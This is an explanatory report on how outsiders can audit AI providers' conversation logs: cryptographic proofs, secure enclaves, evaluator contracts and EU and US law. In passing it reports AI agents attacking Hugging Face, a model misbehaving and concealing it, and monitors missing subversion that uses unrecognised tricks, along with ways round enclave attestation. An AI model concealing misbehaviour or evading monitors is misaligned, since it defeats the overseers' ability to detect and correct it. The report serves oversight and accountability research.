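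A public classifier would also remove a weakness of the customer's version. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) points out that a proof ties an answer to the weights the provider committed to, but those weights are secret and may be trivial ones that do little computation.

Auditors might also want proof that the replies in old logs came from the model named there. FlashProve can't provide this because it covers a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic and always picks the likeliest next token. Providers normally use floating-point arithmetic and some randomness, so an honest provider's logs would fail the test. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that the researchers checked 192 stored replies from ordinary inference, and none matched the whole-number model's top choice at every position.

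Song's system avoids this by recording the calculations of an ordinary model as it runs and proving a random sample of them, allowing for rounding errors. Under its default settings, however, a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or substitute just under half of the words, in every reply and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth would make the proofs about 6.6 times as expensive. Song designed the defaults to catch a provider that sends whole requests to a cheaper model, which is probably the more common way to save money.

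*IMMACULATE* (2026) also uses spot checks. The provider saves about 1 KB of data for each token and returns a commitment to that data with every reply. An auditor posing as a customer then reveals itself and asks for proof. For 20 million conversations of 1,000 tokens, the saved data would come to about 20 TB, which a large provider could easily store. As with any commitments, though, the provider has to start making them before the audit.

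None of these systems has produced a proof about a provider's deployment logs. UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses* reports that neither Anthropic nor any other lab currently plans to deploy FlashProve. Costs have been falling quickly enough that this may change. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes real-time proofs of a frontier model's answers as increasingly plausible in the coming years.

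### Sealed hardware

A less resource-intensive way to show which program ran is to run it inside a secure enclave, as OpenMined did in its trial with Anthropic. The hardware encrypts the enclave's memory with keys that the machine's owner never has. When a program starts, the chip hashes it and signs the hash with a key that can be traced to the manufacturer. Anyone can check this signed statement, called a hardware attestation. It is stronger than a company attestation because the auditor trusts the chip's maker instead of the provider. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains how NVIDIA extends the same protection to the graphics processors that run AI models.

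For the pharmacy audit, the provider and the auditor would agree on a search program and load it into an enclave. The program would hash all the November logs and stop if the root differed from the one the provider had published. Otherwise, it would run the classifier and release only the count. Without seeing any conversations, the auditor would learn that the agreed program had run on the committed logs. *πCreds* (2026) reports that many language-model tasks slow down only slightly in an enclave, so running the classifier on all 20 million conversations would be practical.

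But enclaves have a poor security record. *πCreds* describes attacks that forged attestations on AMD processors. It also describes a practical attack that steals the signing key by tapping the connection between processor and memory, which "completely invalidates attestation guarantees". *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) lists three published attacks through a machine's memory from 2025 and 2026 alone: BadRAM, Battering RAM and TEE.fail.

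Chip makers generally don't promise to stop someone who can open the machine. NVIDIA's description of its H100 protection excludes sophisticated physical attacks, according to noze. That is sensible for a bank that rents computers from a cloud company and mainly worries about hackers. But in an audit, the provider under suspicion may own the computer and the building, so these physical attacks matter most.

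The auditor could ask to run the enclave in a custodian's building. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes putting AI chips in enclosures that show signs of tampering. It also describes how an attacker can disturb a chip's voltage just as it checks a signature, so that it accepts altered software. A large provider would probably need several employees to carry out such an attack and keep quiet about it, so an enclave seems good enough for a routine audit. After a serious incident, when the provider has much more to hide, a machine the provider can't touch would be safer.

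Enclaves are closer to everyday use than zero-knowledge proofs, but not for log audits. According to Beers and Toner, OpenMined's enclave trial used GPT-2, a small public model from 2019. OpenMined's earlier project with Dailymotion used real company records but no enclave, so the researchers had to trust Dailymotion to supply the right data and run their code on it. Beers and Toner list protection against a provider deleting its logs as a feature OpenMined might add later.

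## What contracts let auditors see and publish

No AI company yet gives outsiders cryptographic proofs about its logs, so what an auditor sees depends on the contract the company will sign. Until the summer of 2026, most agreements with outsiders covered tests of new models. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic and OpenAI promised more access. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged in an essay to let independent observers evaluate its strongest models, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". The companies use the term "embedded evaluators" for outside assessors who work inside an AI company for weeks or months.

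At the end of September, President Trump and leading AI executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists the signing companies as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Independent evaluation is one of the accord's four safety measures, but Reuters reported that the accord doesn't specify how the evaluations should work, and that Trump called it "morally binding". A company could therefore probably claim to have kept its promise by letting an outsider review one chapter of one document.

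### The agreements so far

METR has agreements with more of these companies than anyone else discussed here. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their strongest internal models and told it how they used and monitored AI agents. METR concluded that those agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission, but couldn't make it hard to shut down.

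Anthropic announced in September that its first embedded evaluator would be Faculty, the AI business of the consulting company Accenture. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees laptops, office space and access to its internal systems. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is doing a narrower review.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November: METR; Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers; Transluce, which will examine OpenAI's own safety tests; and Goodfire, which analyzes the calculations inside models.

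| Agreement | Records on offer | Who picks them out | What the assessor may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR with four companies | Information on how the companies use and monitor agents | The companies | Its own text, after redactions |
| METR at Anthropic | Internal systems, without customer data | METR | Its own findings, after narrow redactions that it can dispute publicly |
| METR at OpenAI | Transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | METR | Findings, after redactions |
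| Apollo at OpenAI | Training transcripts, and behavior that OpenAI's monitors flagged | Partly OpenAI's monitors | Two reports, after redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's alignment tests and their results | OpenAI | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals during training | Goodfire | Some findings, though it works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

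### Who searches the records

METR has its best access at Anthropic. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* says METR can use roughly the same systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. If those teams can search the transcripts of internal agents, METR can presumably search them too, without asking someone else to run the search. That would be a big change from 2025, when METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report using existing internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees.

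Anthropic doesn't give METR access to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of its models. METR can investigate an agent that misbehaves inside Anthropic, but it couldn't read a conversation like Marta's with the pharmacy chatbot or count how many other people got the same bad advice. The restriction protects customers, but it means that even the most open arrangement any of these companies has offered doesn't cover harm to customers.

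At OpenAI, METR can also do its own searches, but only within the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model practices tasks and earns rewards. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the terms in his newsletter, thezvi. METR sets its own priorities and can revise its searches as it learns more. It can sample transcripts from the run, saved versions of the model, and the records of OpenAI's monitoring for misaligned behavior. Terms like these would have saved the investigators of the Hugging Face attack two weeks.

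But these are training records, not deployment logs, and an agent may behave differently once it has real work and real permissions. METR also wanted to study deployment. Its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* proposes analyzing a developer's internal incidents and whether training may suppress evidence of something worse. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope is "less expansive" than METR's proposal.

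Apollo comes closer to deployment logs. One of the four claims it will assess is that OpenAI's models "have not attempted subversion during internal use", where subversion means covertly working against their developers' intentions. OpenAI has said that Apollo will get access to monitoring systems and the behavior they flagged. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo will also get code, datasets, and results from training runs with any available reasoning.

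Flagged cases are weak evidence that something never happened. Suppose agents attempted subversion ten times and the monitors independently caught each attempt with a probability of 60%. Apollo would almost certainly see at least one. But if all ten attempts used a trick that the monitors didn't recognize, Apollo would see none, just as if nothing had happened. METR also estimates that some internal agent traffic never reaches the monitors, so they can't flag it.

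Apollo can partly make up for this by testing the monitors with invented cases of subversion. The most useful addition would be a right for Apollo to run its own searches over all the internal transcripts, as METR can over the training run.

There is also an indirect argument that monitoring works, which METR (2026) used in June when evaluating GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that later took part in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had told METR about internal incidents in which the model misbehaved, sometimes while trying to conceal it. METR found this reassuring because a company that notices and reports such behavior would probably also notice something worse. This inference is reasonable if the worse behavior is no better hidden. METR added that it might worry more if a future model misbehaved much less, because the model might have learned to evade detection, and that nobody could check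 this without deep access to internal systems.

Transluce will judge whether OpenAI's tests for misaligned behavior are good enough, using the results and supporting data that OpenAI gives it. Goodfire will examine models' internal workings during training. Neither job requires deployment logs, though an auditor of such logs could learn from Transluce's work which kinds of misbehavior OpenAI isn't testing for.

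### What employees can tell an assessor

An employee may know about a forgotten database or a week when the monitor was off. According to UA.News, Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

OpenAI is more restrictive. It selects the employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names. If any other employee approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). This rule would probably deter employees with something embarrassing to report.

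Apollo also can't publish information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

Suppose an approved employee tells Apollo that OpenAI's monitor was off for a weekend in October. Apollo asks OpenAI to confirm this formally and can publish it if OpenAI does. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can look for proof, such as a two-day gap in the monitor's records. If Apollo finds the gap, it can publish the finding, and OpenAI can ask it to redact only confidential details. If Apollo finds nothing, it can report that OpenAI declined an attestation that mattered to Apollo's conclusion about monitoring, but it can't report that the monitor was off.

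Some version of this rule makes sense, since employees can be wrong or repeat rumors. But financial auditors would look for better evidence than another statement from the same company. Under Apollo's rule, OpenAI's formal attestation is enough to make a claim publishable, even though Apollo may have no way to check it. Requesting the attestation also tells OpenAI what Apollo has heard, and since OpenAI chose the interviewees, it could probably guess who said it.

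The independent route depends on how well Apollo can search the records. If Apollo saw only flagged behavior, it would struggle to prove that the monitor was off, because a monitor that isn't running flags nothing. An assessor who can search a complete set of transcripts needs attestations much less often.

### Three dismissals

OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in October 2026, five weeks before it announced the four assessors. The Associated Press reported that the company called their conduct a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that the researchers broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

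The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack. He says the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, and that he replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni later wrote that, in the week of the dismissals, outside auditors were still negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access that Altman had already publicly promised.

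Outsiders can't tell which of these accounts is right without seeing the messages and the policies. A company needs rules about what its staff may send outside. But whoever is right, the dismissals will probably make other employees more careful about what they tell assessors, and the assessors' contracts can do little about that. It would help if OpenAI gave its staff a written list of what they may discuss with Apollo without asking first.

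### Is this employee-like access?

All three former employees see the November agreements as a retreat from Altman's pledge. Korbak called the pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale pointed out that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees.

Mother Jones, which discloses that its parent organization is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, objects that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the assessors' teams. Mowshowitz adds that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers the main purpose of an embedded evaluator. He still thinks the agreements are reasonable if OpenAI treats them as a first step.

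OpenAI replies that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It says assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and can get company statements about things they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, wrote that the assessors will have deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes a list that includes source code, training data and monitoring systems.

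The critics are right about the pledge. None of the four assessors can follow a suspicion from one system to another and ask whoever is likely to know, as an employee can. But METR's access to one training run may be more useful than broader, shallower access, because METR can search the run in ways OpenAI didn't choose. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack could never do that.

### Who decides what the public reads

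OpenAI's contracts used to require outside testers to get its approval before publishing anything. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from these contracts, which treated as confidential everything an unreleased model produced and any of the tester's own work that came from using it. For example, if a tester asked an unreleased model what to do after missing a tablet and it recommended a double dose, the tester couldn't publish that finding without OpenAI's written permission. The terms of the contract were confidential too. In one excerpt, the duty of confidentiality ended after two years, except for trade secrets, but by then most findings about a model would be too old to matter.

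METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a similar nondisclosure agreement. They had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check the text only for confidential information, and METR says it didn't change its conclusions or tone in response to the review. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

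The Frontier Risk Report was an improvement because the four companies had no right to approve the public text. METR sent them a draft a week before publication to give them notice, and made only minor edits in response. The companies could still redact or anonymize non-public information about themselves, and METR marked a redaction only if it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

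METR also chose to leave out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. As in the Hugging Face investigation, it wanted to stay on good terms with them. It did not rank the four companies by the strength of their monitoring, though a regulator or a large customer would probably consider that the most useful result.

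In October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what embedded evaluators could publish, which seemed to contradict their public statements. Amodei had written that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". Two people familiar with the talks said that both companies were still seeking strict control on 5 October, but that Anthropic's position appeared to have softened by 8 October.

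Anthropic replied that the report didn't accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, and that it reserved the right to approve reports only from new evaluators. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said that it redacts confidential information as standard practice, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

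The companies worry that evaluators will take trade secrets to competitors. The risk is real, since an evaluator may learn how a company trains its next model months before anyone else. But evaluators may need the same information to judge the model's safety. For example, the training details that OpenAI cut from the report on the Hugging Face attack might help explain why the agents misbehaved.

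The negotiators discussed having company employees watch the embedded teams at work, which would go against the advice of Brundage and colleagues. Another proposal would bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. If the ban covered whole organizations, METR would have to choose between Anthropic and OpenAI, and nobody could easily compare the two companies. Barring only individuals would be much less disruptive.

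METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality (METR, 2026). At the strictest levels, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a code name. This should prevent most accidental leaks, but it wouldn't stop an evaluator from moving to a rival company a year later. Contracts could require a waiting period before such a move.

On 15 October Anthropic announced the terms of its agreement with METR. The company can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or Anthropic's practices, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR can describe what kind of information Anthropic removed and publicly question the decision without revealing the information. This seems to be the best publication term in any of these agreements, because a company that hides something important risks a public objection from its auditor.

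Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for third-party evaluators. The lowest covers narrow investigations. SecureBio is in this tier and needs approval to publish its review of the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier.

OpenAI's terms with Apollo are fairly close to Anthropic's with METR. OpenAI can't ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavorable, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. But OpenAI can remove the evidence behind a conclusion, so readers may have to trust Apollo's judgment without seeing that evidence. It can also withhold information from Apollo because of security risks, technical difficulty or intellectual property. Transluce has even less freedom because it can't publish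 results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which may be the most capable ones.

### Who pays and who chooses

Anthropic will pay Accenture directly. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. Anthropic says that in the long run funding should come from pooled or government sources, but for now the evaluator's income depends on the company it evaluates. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, although some decline, and says payment never depends on the results, but assessors who want another contract still have a reason to be lenient.

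METR avoids this by relying on donations. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR takes no compensation for its risk assessments, though companies give it access to their models and free usage. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, still questions METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, while METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. METR's dependence on companies for access may matter more than its donors. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

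More than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter in September setting minimum conditions for embedded evaluators. Under those conditions, AI companies shouldn't own or govern the evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make payments that depend on the findings. Anthropic's fee to Accenture could meet the last condition. The condition on other business is harder to judge, because Accenture helps companies and governments adopt AI and may benefit if the models it evaluates succeed.

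Goodfire is also a borderline case. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the offer down. The refusal suggests Goodfire is independent, but its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like ordinary contract work. The work may make OpenAI's models safer without the public learning much about how safe they are.

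In all these cases the companies decide whom to invite. A company could pass over an assessor known for harsh reports without breaking any agreement.

### Leaving quietly

The four companies in the Frontier Risk Report could withdraw at any point before they approved the use of their non-public information, and METR would not have told the public that they had withdrawn. METR offered these terms to get the companies to take part, and they may have been necessary for a first attempt.

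Companies with the worst results have the most reason to withdraw from such a review. Suppose ten companies join, three have serious problems, and two of those three withdraw. The published report would cover eight companies, one of them with serious problems, and readers would conclude that the rate was about 13% when it was 30%. METR could largely prevent this error without naming anyone by publishing how many companies started the review and how many finished.

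An assessor working inside a company is harder to remove without anyone noticing, especially after a public announcement, but the company can still let the agreement expire. Apollo's engagement at OpenAI lasts four months, and Transluce's initial one lasts six weeks, with a longer follow-up intended for early 2027. METR's next assessment of OpenAI's monitors is the one most likely to involve records of agents in actual use, but it depends on METR and OpenAI agreeing on its scope.

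## What the law lets auditors demand and forbids providers to share

Europe and several American states now require AI companies to keep logs, publish safety reports or hire auditors. The EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to giving outside auditors a right to access users' conversations, but so far it covers only one chatbot. Privacy law limits what providers can share, even voluntarily.

### Logs under the EU's AI Act

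The AI Act has its strictest rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets credit, and AI in some regulated products, including medical devices. According to *Article 12* in the European Commission's guide to the Act, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records have to help people identify risks and monitor the system, but that may not require the full text of every conversation. A provider could argue that it only has to log that a chatbot gave dosage advice at 21:14, which wouldn't show an auditor what the advice was.

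Under Article 19 (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu), the provider must keep the logs it controls for at least six months unless other laws, particularly on data protection, provide otherwise. That minimum is about six times as long as AI companies usually keep business traffic. Businesses that use a high-risk system have a similar duty, according to the appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping*.

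Only officials have a right to see deployment logs. *Art. 21 AI Act Cooperation with competent authorities*, on ai-act-law.eu, requires a provider to open its logs to a competent authority that makes a reasoned request. A university or a nonprofit like METR can't make such a request.

In amendments adopted this year, the European Union postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It did so because technical standards and national regulators weren't ready. Systems already on the market by the new dates are exempt until their design changes significantly. Chatbots change often, so the exemption may not cover them for long.

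Marta's pharmacy chatbot probably isn't high-risk if it only repeats official leaflets. If it worked out doses for individual patients, it might count as a medical device, and the logging rules could then apply from August 2028.

### What EU officials can take

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has stronger powers over a narrower group of systems. Under the 2026 amendments, it alone supervises most products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. It also supervises AI that is part of the largest online platforms and search engines.

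The office can inspect a company's premises in the EU, copy its records and question its staff. It can also order the company to keep any data needed to check compliance, which would stop the 30-day deletion if the order came early enough. It can appoint independent auditors to help. Unlike any of the assessors at OpenAI or Anthropic, these auditors would have a client other than the company they examine.

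The office can make a simple request for information, which a company may ignore but may not answer misleadingly. If the office instead demands the information by formal decision, it can fine a company that refuses up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. A company with €20 billion in annual turnover could be fined up to about €2.7 million a day.

The office can use these powers only to enforce the AI Act, and the Act's logging duties haven't started yet. The Act also exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were being tested, and about 95% of them ran on an unreleased model, so the office might have had trouble obtaining their transcripts with these powers.

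### Evaluators under the code of practice

General-purpose models have their own rules, and in July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice that companies can sign to help show they comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter, which covers the most powerful models, agree to have qualified outsiders evaluate a model's most serious risks, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or the company has searched for a suitable evaluator and found none. They also agree to give some outside evaluators free access, after release, to the model, its chain of thought and a version with the fewest safeguards.

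Evaluators therefore get a model to test and the records of their own tests, but not other people's conversations. The code includes privacy-preserving analysis of logs only as one of several methods a company might use to monitor its own model. Signing the code is voluntary, and in the 2026 amendments the EU describes such codes as having "limited legal effect".

### ChatGPT becomes a search engine

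The Digital Services Act regulates online platforms and search engines, with extra duties for those that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", making it the first AI chatbot on the list (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* put ChatGPT's monthly users at 159 million. The Commission classed it as a search engine because it answers people's queries partly by searching the web.

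OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the extra duties. According to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, these include assessing and reducing risks to children, elections and users' physical and mental well-being. These risks are much broader than the catastrophes that American laws on advanced AI cover.

Under Article 37 of the Digital Services Act, OpenAI must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. It must give the auditor access to "all relevant data and premises", answer questions and avoid influencing the result. If OpenAI stated that ChatGPT rarely encouraged teenagers to harm themselves, the auditor could reasonably ask to read conversations, because a summary written by OpenAI would be weak evidence. But OpenAI chooses the auditor, and an auditor who can't check something must explain why in the report and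 leave any enforcement to the Commission. The first report will probably arrive around January 2028.

Under the 2026 amendments, the Commission can use information gathered under the Digital Services Act, including from such an audit, to enforce the AI Act only if the company agrees. It also needs the company's agreement to use information gathered under the AI Act to enforce the Digital Services Act.

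### Researchers with a regulator behind them

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act creates a second route, for academic and nonprofit researchers who study serious risks to the public in the EU. A researcher applies to a national regulator, which for ChatGPT is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán. The regulator checks that the applicant belongs to a research organization, has no commercial interest in the result and can keep the data safe. It then sends the company a formal request. The company has 15 days to ask for changes. It can do so only if it doesn't have the data or if access would seriously endanger security or trade secrets, and it must propose an alternative.

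The Commission's detailed rules for this process have applied since October 2025. The regulator decides whether the researcher receives a copy of the data or works in a secure environment, which a third party can operate. The regulator therefore approves access as an intermediary, and the operator could be a custodian in the full sense. The company must also provide documentation, such as a codebook that explains each field, and normally can't forbid standard analysis software, whereas the publishers suing OpenAI had to argue over both documentation and software.

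Nobody yet knows how regulators will treat a request for private chats with ChatGPT. Unlike most posts on a social network, a conversation about a divorce isn't meant for an audience. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) expect supervision over the coming months to settle many of the questions the designation raises. The designation won't help Marta, since it covers ChatGPT but not a pharmacy's chatbot that runs on OpenAI's model.

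### Audits in Illinois

California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but neither gives outside auditors a right to see logs. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains that such laws generally leave developers to assess and disclose their own risks.

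Illinois copied most of this model and added an audit requirement, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls it the first American law to require annual outside audits of large developers. The law applies to companies with over $500 million in annual revenue that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. A company whose models were all trained with less computing power is exempt, no matter how many people use them.

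From 1 January 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each of these companies to hire an auditor every year and provide "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit. The audit rules don't mention logs. The company can't withhold materials just because they contain trade secrets, but it can make the auditor read them on its premises and forbid notes or copies.

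Whether a log is necessary depends on the purpose of the audit, which is to check whether the company followed the Act's requirements, including its own published safety framework. The framework covers catastrophic risk, meaning incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It must also address the risks of using models inside the company, so transcripts of internal agents should often qualify. If the company promises to block requests for help with biological weapons, some customer conversations should qualify too, but a conversation in which the model gave one pharmacy customer bad advice would not.

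The Act has no procedure for settling a dispute over what is necessary. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for a first failure to have the required audit and up to $3 million for later ones, but withholding records isn't a separate offense. Only the attorney general can sue, and would have to argue that an audit done without those records doesn't meet the law's requirements.

In Illinois, the auditor's report must describe the information reviewed, but it doesn't have to describe the requests that the company turned down. The company can redact the published report if it explains why, and the attorney general's copy can have the same redactions. So the company will probably choose most of what the auditor sees, unless auditors refuse to sign reports based on too little information.

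### A stronger bill in Congress

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026 with support from both parties. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action since the bill's referral to two House committees on 23 July. The bill will lapse in early January, when a new Congress begins, unless it passes first.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require audits similar to those in Illinois, but the auditor could see "records" and "systems" as well as materials, which covers logs. Companies with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a federally licensed assessor, who would report at least every six months. These companies could protect trade secrets only with narrowly tailored rules, and the assessor would have to report any significant limit on access. Denying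 access could cost a company $1 million a day.

Under these provisions, OpenAI could still have asked the investigators in the Hugging Face case to work under security rules, but it would have had more trouble limiting them to 18 days of records. A federal official could also have ordered a new assessment right after the incident. OpenAI would still have chosen the assessor from the licensed ones and paid for the assessment.

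| Law | Who can ask | What they can get | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Public authorities | Logs, on a reasoned request | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, AI Office's powers | The office, with any auditors it appoints | Copies of records, and an order to preserve them | August 2026 |
| Code of practice | Evaluators who deal with the company | A model to test, but no logs | Voluntary |
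| Digital Services Act, Article 37 | An auditor the company hires | "All relevant data", which can include logs | January 2027 for ChatGPT |
| Digital Services Act, Article 40 | Researchers whom a regulator approves | The data in the regulator's request | January 2027 for ChatGPT |
| California and New York | No outside auditor | Reports that the developer writes | January 2026 and January 2027 |
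| Illinois | An auditor the company hires | "Reasonably necessary" materials, mostly as the company sees it | January 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act | An auditor or licensed assessor the company hires | Records and systems | Only a bill |

### European privacy law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies even when another European law gives someone a right to data. A provider therefore needs a legal basis to share conversations with an auditor. If EU or national law requires an audit, that duty can be the basis. In a voluntary audit, the provider would probably rely on its "legitimate interests", which it has to weigh against the interests of the users. Asking users for consent would be slow and wouldn't cover other people they wrote about, such as a husband or colleague.

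The law gives extra protection to information about health, religion, political opinions and sex life. To share it, a provider needs more than a legitimate interest. It also needs something like the person's explicit consent, or a law that allows the sharing for research or an important public interest. Marta's message about her blood-pressure tablets is health data. A provider can't easily remove all such details from a million chats, and an auditor of medical advice needs them, so voluntarily handing over raw European conversations would be very hard to defend.

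The GDPR also limits why data can be shared and how much. People type messages to get an answer, so an audit has to be compatible with that purpose or have its own justification. The rules are more lenient for research. The provider may share only data that is "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary". This may favor a query run by the provider if the auditor can work from a count, since the auditor then doesn't need the conversations. But the auditor can reply that a count nobody can check isn't adequate evidence. Reading a small random sample of conversations alongside the count seems to satisfy both the adequacy and necessity requirements.

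A provider might try to avoid some of this by hiring the auditor as its "processor", a contractor who handles data on its behalf. But a processor has to follow the client's instructions, and an auditor who does that isn't independent. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, treats an accounting firm, for example, as responsible for the data in its own right if the firm decides for itself which of a client's records it needs.

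Truly anonymous data falls outside the GDPR. In September 2025 the EU's highest court held that data with the names replaced by codes isn't always personal data for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify anyone. That could make it easier for providers to share de-identified logs. But language models have become good at working out who wrote a text, so an auditor with long conversations and a web connection will struggle to show that they can't identify anyone. An auditor working on a locked-down machine with no internet access has a better case.

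### A 1986 law meets the chatbot

The main obstacle in American law is the Stored Communications Act, which Congress passed in 1986 with email and rented computer storage in mind. It forbids companies that offer such services to the public from knowingly disclosing the contents of their customers' communications. The exceptions include consent, emergencies, reports of child sexual abuse material, and disclosures necessary to run the service or protect the provider's own rights or property, but there is none for audits.

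It is unsettled whether the act covers chatbots. Suppose Marta lived in Chicago and used a provider's own app. One view is that the provider is the recipient of her messages, as an airline would be if she wrote to it, and a recipient can agree to disclose them. Another view is that the app is a computing service that processes her data. The act covers such data only if the provider may not use it for other services. Many consumer terms let the provider train models on conversations, so the act may not cover them. In 2024 a California appeals court accepted a similar argument about Snap and Meta, and the state's supreme court then agreed to review the decision.

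AI services sold to businesses look more like the computing services Congress had in mind, because the contracts usually restrict what the provider can do with the traffic. An auditor could get the pharmacy's conversations by asking the pharmacy, which could consent to disclosure as the customer. Group chats, in which several people talk to each other and to a model, are close to ordinary messaging and probably have the strongest protection.

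The act is much looser about records that don't reveal contents. A provider can give a private auditor account numbers and the times and lengths of conversations, though it can't freely give them to the government. In Marta's record, the time and the model version would be safe to share. It's less clear whether the classifier label "medical, low risk" would be, because it reveals something about what she wrote.

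Removing the sender's name doesn't clearly help, since the act protects the message whether or not a reader knows who sent it. Letting an auditor read the message at the provider's office is probably a disclosure too. A count of 500 double doses would be much safer, because it reveals nothing about any particular message.

### A million conversations for an Illinois auditor

Suppose that in 2028 an Illinois auditor is examining a provider whose safety framework promises to block 95% of requests for help with biological weapons. The auditor asks for a random sample of a million conversations from the previous month. The provider can first ask whether the auditor needs them.

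If one conversation in 100,000 contains such a request, a sample of a million will hold about ten. A filter that blocks 95% of these requests would stop all ten about 60% of the time, and one that blocks only 80% would do so about 11% of the time. So even a perfect result would be weak evidence for the company's promise, and the provider could fairly say that a million raw conversations aren't "reasonably necessary". The auditor would learn more by running its own classifier on the provider's machines over the whole month's 100 million conversations. These should contain about 1,000 such requests, and the auditor could read some of the conversations the classifier flagged and a sample of those it didn't.

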